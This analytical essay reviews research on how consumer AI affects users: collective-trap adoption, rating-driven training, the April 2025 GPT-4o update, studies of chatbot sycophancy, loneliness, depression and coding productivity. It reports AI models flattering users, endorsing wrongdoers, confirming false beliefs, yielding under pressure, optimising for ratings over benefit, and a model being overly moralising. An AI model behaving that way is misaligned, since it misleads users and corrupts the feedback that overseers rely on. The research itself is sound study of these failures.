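The first row is the usual measure of consumer surplus, and it makes TikTok look valuable. In the last row, the value is negative. If the average student would want $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, and would pay $24 to have everyone quit, then being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Most of TikTok's apparent value therefore comes from not being left out.

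A product can become a collective trap even if nobody is impulsive or mistaken. Early users join because they like it. Each new user then makes life slightly worse for those who stay away, until some of them join too, even though they would prefer that the product had never existed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) find that TikTok and Instagram produce a gain on the standard measure, but a loss once the measure includes effects on non-users.

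Students disagreed. By their own account, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off if everyone left the app, so up to 40% would not. The split was closer for Instagram, where 46% would have been better off. Young adults on a campus may also feel more social pressure than people elsewhere. But the researchers asked the same students about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% would prefer a world without it. People therefore don't say they would be happier without a technology just because a researcher asks.

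### The nearest test for AI

No published study appears to have run this experiment on people who use AI themselves. In the closest one, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked parents in the United States, Britain and Canada what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. Parents answered for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

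According to *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, one in every 100 participants would receive either the subscription or a random sum of money, depending on the price they had named. Only half of the parents passed a test of their understanding of this arrangement, and the researchers excluded the rest.

Parents would pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. They may have taken other families' choices as a sign that the product was good. The researchers tested this by telling some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. Parents given the higher number didn't think better of the product, which suggests that the motive for paying more was a fear of falling behind.

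The researchers also told some parents about an experiment in which students who had used AI did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but what they would pay barely changed. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who heard only about benefits. In a later experiment, stronger warnings did reduce what parents would pay, though they still paid more when more of the other teenagers used AI.

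These results fit the pattern of a trap, but they are weaker evidence than the results for TikTok. In a repeat of the experiment in which each parent considered only one situation, parents would pay an average of $17.98 when 20% of other teenagers used AI and $26.02 when 80% did. So they would pay about two-thirds as much even when few other teenagers used it. The question about a ban involved no money, and without the warning most parents did not want one. When parents who let their child use AI but favoured a ban explained why, the most common kind of answer was the fear of falling behind, but only about 20% mentioned it.

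In a smaller experiment with 202 parents, 56% supported banning an app that simply solves maths problems, compared with 39% for one that tutors the student. Parents would pay more for either app as more teenagers used it. Competition can therefore raise demand for a tool whether or not most people want it banned.

The evidence for adults is only suggestive. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. That is far more than the 5% of students who wished Maps didn't exist. But the poll included people who don't use AI, and respondents didn't have to give anything up. Someone who answers this way may be thinking of jobs or fake pictures, and might still want $100 to give up their own chatbot.

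Some uses of AI are much more likely to be traps than others. A tourist who uses AI to translate menus and a job applicant who uses it to polish cover letters might each want $50 to give it up for a month. If everyone else gave it up too, the tourist would still want about $50, but the applicant might want nothing, because AI mainly helps applicants compete with each other.

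## When users approve of answers that serve them badly

In surveys and payment experiments, people give their views on AI in general. Chatbot companies also collect opinions on particular answers, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked the answer, which a usage figure can't show, but most users click before they find out whether the answer helped them. Companies also use the clicks to shape later models.

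### How ratings shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains and tests its models. During training, a model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers also commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests in which a small number of users try the new version, and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it.

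A rating is a proxy for something harder to measure. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan that won't work. Of the answers the model might give, 60% are correct but blunt, 39% are correct and tactful, and 1% are flattering and wrong. Users rate these three kinds of answer 4, 7 and 8 out of 10, but the benefit to the user is 4, 6 and −3. The table shows what happens if a developer generates several answers and always picks the highest-rated one.

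| Answers to pick from | Average rating | Average benefit | Picks that are flattering and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 1% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4% |
| 32 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 100 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 63% |

At first the user gains, because tactful answers replace blunt ones. After that, only flattery can push the rating higher. With these invented numbers, users badly overrate just one answer in a hundred, so a developer who checked a sample of ordinary answers before optimising for ratings would find that ratings track benefit well. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

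### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of good advice. It also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update on the strength of the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had seen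 enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI had asked users which version they preferred, followed their answer, and then decided that the answer had misled it. It published no measurements of how people fared with the update, so we can't tell from its account how much harm the update did. Users also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other things, that weekend. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

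### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is writing to the authorities about a plan to clear a forest, a chatbot could disempower them by convincing them that the forest is scrubland, pressuring them into caring less about it, or drafting a letter that doesn't express their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

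The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs, as when a chatbot confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

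These rates are approximate. Over 95% of Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and that margin would include a "moderate" case classified as "severe".

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subject areas.

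The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values. For example, some of the users who acted this way had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once. One explanation is that people mark a chatbot down for harm they have noticed, and a person who holds a false belief doesn't know that it is false.

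But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these cases. The signs of distorted actions and judgements often included regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. People who discovered weeks later that they had believed something false would mostly be missing from these cases.

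Sharma and colleagues point out two further limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of the prose in a letter but not of the advice to send it. Users also had no alternative answer to compare, and might have liked a more careful reply even better. The ratings therefore show that users didn't find these conversations off-putting, but they don't show that users preferred them to something healthier.

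Training doesn't simply reproduce users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and used a standard preference model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so using the model neither worsened the problem nor removed it.

### Experiments with agreeable and critical AI

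Experiments can supply the comparison that these ratings lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026; preprint October 2025) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

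They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of chat discussing a real conflict from their lives with an AI that took one of the two approaches. The table shows how ratings from people who got the endorsing AI differed from those of people who got the critical one.

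| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the endorsing one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who believed an AI had written it thought less of the reply, but it swayed them just as much.

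So people preferred the AI that left them less willing to make up with the other person. It is harder to say whether it left them worse off. In the real conflicts, the researchers didn't know who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The effect was also smallest in those conflicts, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with nearly one and a half in the first experiment. And the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

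The experiments also had no group that went without AI, so the endorsing AI may have made people more stubborn than they would have been alone, or the critical one may have made them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version of the AI. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are much more favourable to AI. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or had no chat before making their final choice.

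The ordinary AI was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it still moved people away from their first inclination. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.81 SD apart with AI, compared with 1.03 SD without it. It also reduced their errors by 0.12 SD on questions with a correct answer. Even an agreeable adviser may mention something the user hadn't thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart. The more sycophantic AI, 77% of whose considerations were supportive, had almost none of this moderating effect, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

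Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot of it. People may like mild agreement best. An investment decision also threatens a person's self-image less than a quarrel with a friend does, which probably matters too.

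People may also dislike flattery when they recognise it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links some kinds of perceived sycophancy with lower trust and lower ratings of information quality. Flattery is more of a problem when people mistake it for a fair opinion, and Cheng's participants often described the endorsing AI as "objective" or "fair".

### When ratings track usefulness

In many ordinary cases, a user's rating is a good guide to whether an answer served them well. OpenAI had more reason than most to distrust thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Anthropic (2026) describes early results from a University of Oxford group in which users seemed satisfied when Claude simply helped them, but pushed back when it refused or disagreed. A developer who cared only about user satisfaction would therefore have some reason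 to avoid disagreement.

Users also check answers and leave tools that work poorly. In the Elon survey, Rainie and Anderson found that 66% of language-model users check answers against other sources, 46% compare several models, and 51% had abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly. Programmers would soon stop using a chatbot whose code looked good but didn't run. Novelty can also wear off, and an AI's early appeal faded in one month-long trial.

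Like usage, these corrections are most reliable where people can quickly see the results. Someone can run a program to see if it works, but it is much harder to check whether they were unfair to their sister, and they may no longer be speaking to the people who could best tell them.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI also turned to judges other than users. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, which cut unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly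 more often too discouraging or moralising.

Tests by outsiders still find plenty of sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had one language model play a user who keeps pressing for a preferred answer over five messages, and another judge the replies. In 390 such conversations, chatbots gave in, flattered the user or otherwise let the user's wishes distort their judgement at rates from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About a third of these failures were severe. Nearly all came after the first reply, so tests of single answers would miss most of them.

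The researchers built the conversations to provoke sycophancy and favoured the harder ones, so these results don't estimate how often it occurs in everyday use. The test is also too new to measure progress since 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models on their own measure and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

Pulipaka and colleagues also changed the models' standing instructions. They counted sycophantic failures in one set of conversations and cold failures in a separate set of 110. In a cold failure, the chatbot ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings or circumstances.

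| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A sycophancy score is also a proxy, and a company that scored its models on nothing else would choose the second row and get a chatbot that often brushes past a user's distress. The instructions in the third row are a better compromise, but the researchers tuned them to their own scoring rules, so the results may not carry over to other conversations. They ask developers not to train on the test, since a model could learn to score well with the judge without becoming more honest or considerate.

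### What developers aim for and what outsiders can check

OpenAI says it rewards correct, helpful and safe answers as well as ones that users like. It also says that the weight it gives each of these signals shapes how the model behaves, and the trouble in April 2025 came from a change in those weights. OpenAI has published its list of aims, but outsiders can't see the weights.

After the episode, OpenAI also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should catch more of the messages people regret sending. It would catch fewer false beliefs, because a person can be satisfied with one for years.

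Outsiders can test the models, but they may not be testing what users get. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, the connection programmers use, while most people use an app, which may add its own instructions or a memory of past chats. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two by sending the same prompts both ways. In one test, a model gets both sides of the same quarrel, each told as the user's own story. A model that finds the user blameless both times is being sycophantic, no matter who was at fault. The size of the effect that Pulipaka and colleagues got from instructions alone suggests how much an app's hidden settings could matter.

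Companies can also measure what happens in live conversations. OpenAI does this for signs of emotional reliance, among other things, and notes that its offline tests focus on cases closer to the worst. Outsiders rarely get live data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. They could publish results that Anthropic disliked, but they saw only totals. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and its mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo, but the totals don't show how that work turned out.

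Companies could find out more by extending the A/B tests they already run. A developer could randomly give half of a group of volunteers a less agreeable version of its chatbot. A month later, it could ask all the volunteers which advice they had followed and how it had turned out, and have outside researchers check whether a sample of their beliefs were true. If the more agreeable version got more thumbs-up ratings but left people with more regrets and more false beliefs, the developer would know not to rely on those ratings.

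## Whether heavy users fare better or worse

People rate a chatbot's answer within seconds, but any effect on their mood or friendships could take months to appear. To look for slower effects, researchers often compare heavy users with everyone else. Most of these studies find that people who turn to chatbots for company or other personal reasons are somewhat more depressed or lonely than people who don't. But people who are already depressed or lonely may be more likely to turn to chatbots, which could produce the same pattern even if chatbots helped them.

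### Daily use and depression

For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people online in spring 2025, of whom 10.3% used AI at least once a day. Participants said how often they had experienced each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, which gave a score from 0 to 27. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for referring someone for treatment.

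After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depression than people who never used it, a difference of about 0.16 SD. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than those who never did, so the heaviest users were no more depressed than people who used it once a day. That counts slightly against the idea that every extra session does more damage, though both estimates are uncertain by about half a point.

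Daily users also had 29% higher odds of scoring 10 or more, a smaller difference than it sounds. Among people who used AI less than daily, 26% scored that high. Raising their odds by 29% would bring that to about 31%, or 5 more people in every 100.

In the paper's results, the link was strongest among people aged 45 to 64, whose odds were 54% higher, although its summary says it was strongest among younger users. The researchers found no clear link among 18- to 24-year-olds, but only 214 people that age used AI daily, so the survey could easily have missed a link.

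### Three explanations for one gap

Perlis and colleagues say their results fit three explanations equally well. AI could make people depressed, depression could lead people to use AI, or something else could cause both.

Depression wouldn't have to change many people's habits to produce the gap. In the same survey, about 12.5% of those who scored 10 or more used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of everyone else. If 3 in every 100 depressed people had taken up daily use because they felt low, that would account for the whole unadjusted difference. Chatbots could even have been helping them, since someone whose score fell from 16 to 13 thanks to a chatbot would still raise the daily users' average, which was 7.4.

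Something else could just as easily cause both the low mood and the frequent use. A person who loses a job, for example, may feel low and also use a chatbot every day to write applications. The researchers adjusted for income, but not for recent job loss or earlier psychiatric diagnoses. They did test one possible shared cause, social media use, and found that it didn't explain the link.

The same problem can arise inside a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different types of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant effects of conversation type. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so this result is only a correlation.

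*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which people gave up AI. The effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time they had been spending on AI each day, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. If long hours with AI made people lonely, those who spent the most time on it should have gained most from stopping.

### Work, companionship and other purposes

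Perlis and colleagues looked at each purpose separately and found that personal use was associated with depression scores about 0.3 points higher. They found no clear link for work or school use.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, looked more closely at why people use chatbots, among 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. They measured intensity of use by asking how much chatbots were part of users' everyday lives, and well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. More intensive users reported higher well-being, but the 12% of participants who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being.

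The table shows their model's predictions, in points on the well-being scale. It compares each group with users of average intensity whose main purpose was something other than companionship, such as entertainment. "Low" and "high" mean 1 SD below and above the average.

| Main purpose | Low intensity | Average intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
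| Anything else | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the negative link with companionship was stronger among intensive users. The gap between the two rows does widen, mainly because intensive use for other purposes went with higher well-being. Intensive companionship users were hardly worse off than light ones.

Even that higher well-being may come partly from how the researchers measured intensity. Their measure included feeling proud of using chatbots, which cheerful people may be more likely to report. In the analysis of chat histories shared by 237 users, intensity had no clear link with well-being, while companionship was still associated with lower well-being.

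Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, so some of them probably had lower well-being before they started using it. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship with a chatbot made up for having few close ties.

European surveys show a similar pattern. *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,663 adults in six countries in autumn 2023. Between 9% and 18% used social chatbots, and these users reported more psychological distress in all six countries and more loneliness in four. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,300 people in which those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were often lonelier.

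The same link in six countries is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show whether chatbot use causes distress or distress leads to chatbot use, because unhappy people in every country may turn to chatbots for comfort. *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) reports that chatbot use in the six countries was unrelated to how often people met others face to face. That counts against the idea that chatbots were replacing human company, at least in 2023. The researchers compared anyone who used chatbots with people who never did, so many of the users may have used them only lightly.

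*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found that depressive symptoms were linked to what students used AI for, but not to how often they used it. Students who used it to search for information, translate or create things had slightly fewer symptoms. Those who used it for writing help, programming or companionship had slightly more, and the link was weaker for companionship than for writing help. It would therefore be too simple to call working with AI harmless and seeking company from it harmful. Nor does the link show that writing help causes symptoms, since a student who is behind with an essay may be both miserable and in need of help.

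### Following the same people for a year

A single survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 26–30% of participants in each survey used chatbots socially, for example for company or advice on life decisions.

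People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who had increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Loneliness may therefore lead people to use chatbots more, which may then make them lonelier.

The evidence that chatbots add to loneliness is weaker than the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, because it comes from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a more stable self-image, which a chatbot probably wouldn't change much. That may be right, but Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

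Tracking changes in the same people helps rule out lasting differences between them, such as shyness, but not causes that change during the year. If a woman's closest friend moves away in May, she might start talking to a chatbot in June and feel isolated by October, when the friend has stopped visiting. The surveys would record the chatbot use first and the isolation second, although the move caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and relocations, but questions about a person's own life wouldn't cover a friend's move.

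Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier well-being and use at the second survey, they found no clear direct link between how intensively people used chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later. They did find a small indirect link through continued use. Intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey spent less time with others and had lower well-being. Through this indirect link, 1 SD more intensity at the start went with well-being 0.03 SD lower a year later.

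The researchers argue that lasting companionship with AI may lower well-being by displacing human company. But they measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being all in the second survey. Someone who became unhappy during the year might have seen fewer friends and talked to chatbots more as a result. On this point, the study can't show which came first any better than a single survey could.

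It also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Participants with higher well-being were less likely to return, as were more intensive users, so the study may have lost many heavy users who were doing well. The study's statistical correction can remove only part of the resulting bias.

### How a rare harm disappears in an average

Most of these results are averages or trends across many people, which can hide severe harm to a few. Suppose AI raises the depression score of 1 user in 1,000 by 14 points, from a typical 6 to a very high 20, and has no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by 0.014 points, or about 0.002 SD. A randomised trial would need roughly 3.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A study of 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including no one who was harmed.

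But among a billion users, the same harm would affect a million people. If the other 999 in every 1,000 each improved by 0.02 points, too little for any of them to notice, the average would improve slightly.

Average time spent can hide heavy users in the same way. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said less than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. For every million teenage users, that could still be nearly 20,000 people.

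### Accounts of severe harm

Researchers can look for rare harms by starting with people who report them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and found three patterns: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot for company, and endlessly pursuing questions. People wrote that chatbots interfered with the rest of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop.

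Relapse is good evidence of a self-control problem, so these accounts help answer critics who doubt that chatbot addiction exists. The accounts can't show how common such addiction is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked".

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study of people who used Replika, a companion app. The researchers found that the app could support its users, but that the users' Reddit posts also showed increasing signs of distress. The distress could come from the app or from the troubles that led people to it.

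A single case can show in detail how a chatbot might contribute to harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Having the chatbot may have made it easier to keep those thoughts from people who could have helped, but she might otherwise have told nobody.

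US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in 2026 over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. Lawsuits can uncover chat logs and internal documents that researchers never see, which may show how a harm happened and what a company knew about it. But lawyers choose cases they think they can win, and their claims are allegations until a court has tested them. The court would decide whether the company broke the law and wouldn't need to count how many users it harmed.

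OpenAI says in *Update on mental health related work* that its safety work helps bring the benefits of AI to everyday people. It cites the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, which include safety notifications to parents, and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These measures may well prevent some harm, but we can't infer from them how much harm remains.

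To turn case reports into a rate, we would need to know how many cases went unreported. Suppose journalists and courts had documented 100 cases among a billion users. If there were no others, the rate would be 1 in 10 million. If they had documented only one case in a thousand, it would be 1 in 10,000. Some of the 100 people might have suffered the same harm without a chatbot, which would lower both figures.

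### Company figures on users in crisis

Companies are better placed to estimate rates because they can examine conversations from all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who show possible signs of three problems. The last column converts those shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported at the time.

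| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

The figures for psychosis and suicidal intent count people in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any service with this many users will have some who are in crisis. ChatGPT may have made things worse for some of them, led others to call a helpline, and made no difference to the rest. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT can only come from using it, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether the attached users would have been better off without ChatGPT.

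Even the counts are uncertain. OpenAI compares finding these conversations to testing for a rare disease, where a good test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 users in every million are in crisis, and a system flags 80% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The reported rate would be 0.14%, nearly three times the true rate, even though the system missed 100 people in crisis.

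Human reviewers could correct some of these mistakes, but there are too many conversations for them to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users showed signs of suicidal intent every week, to almost 8%, if they were different people each week.

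### Large benefits that averages hide

Averages can also hide large benefits to a few people. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* describes a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Even if each of those 30 gained 2 SD in well-being, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.06 SD.

These reports have many of the same weaknesses as reports of harm. The students couldn't know what they would have done without Replika, and the 3% who reported this benefit tell us little about chatbot users in general. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the Replika users in the study were much lonelier than comparable students, so they may have had more to gain from a companion, and perhaps more to lose.

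News coverage probably under-represents the large benefits of AI use compared with the severe harms. A death may lead to a lawsuit and months of coverage, while someone who gets through a bad night with a chatbot's help has no reason to tell a reporter. A survey like the one of Replika users can find such benefits, but it under-represents severe harms, because anyone who died after turning to the app for help could not answer it.

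## Trials of work and learning: does AI help with the task, and afterwards?

Differences between heavy users of AI and everyone else may always reflect who chooses to use it rather than what it does. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random, and they have done so most often for work and study, where they can time a task or mark an exam. These trials can measure how well people do with the tool, how well they do later without it, and how much they think it helped. The three results can differ for the same person. A student may finish tonight's problems sooner with a chatbot, do worse in next month's exam, and believe that the chatbot helped with both.

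### Gains on the task

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and the quality of their writing was 18% higher. Another early study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Novices gained more, and the most experienced agents gained very little. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

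Making workers faster doesn't necessarily make a company more productive. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but it compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that hadn't yet. Programmers became more productive at coding, but their firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, which can carry out whole coding tasks, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

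Suppose a new feature takes 4 hours to write and 6 hours to review and test. If AI halves the writing time, the programmer would truthfully report writing code twice as fast, but the feature would still take 8 hours instead of 10, a saving of 20%. If the reviewer then needs an extra hour because the code is less familiar, the saving falls to 10%.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of how well people judge their own gains from AI. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI allowed. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was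 allowed. Fortune reports that the result also surprised the researchers.

METR suggested that the developers knew their large, mature projects so well that AI could add little, and that they lost time checking and correcting its code. Their mistake about their own speed is understandable, since they never did the same task with and without AI, and typing less may feel like going faster.

The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and METR soon tried to update it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

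| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same 16 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. The trial probably understates the gain, because a growing share of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

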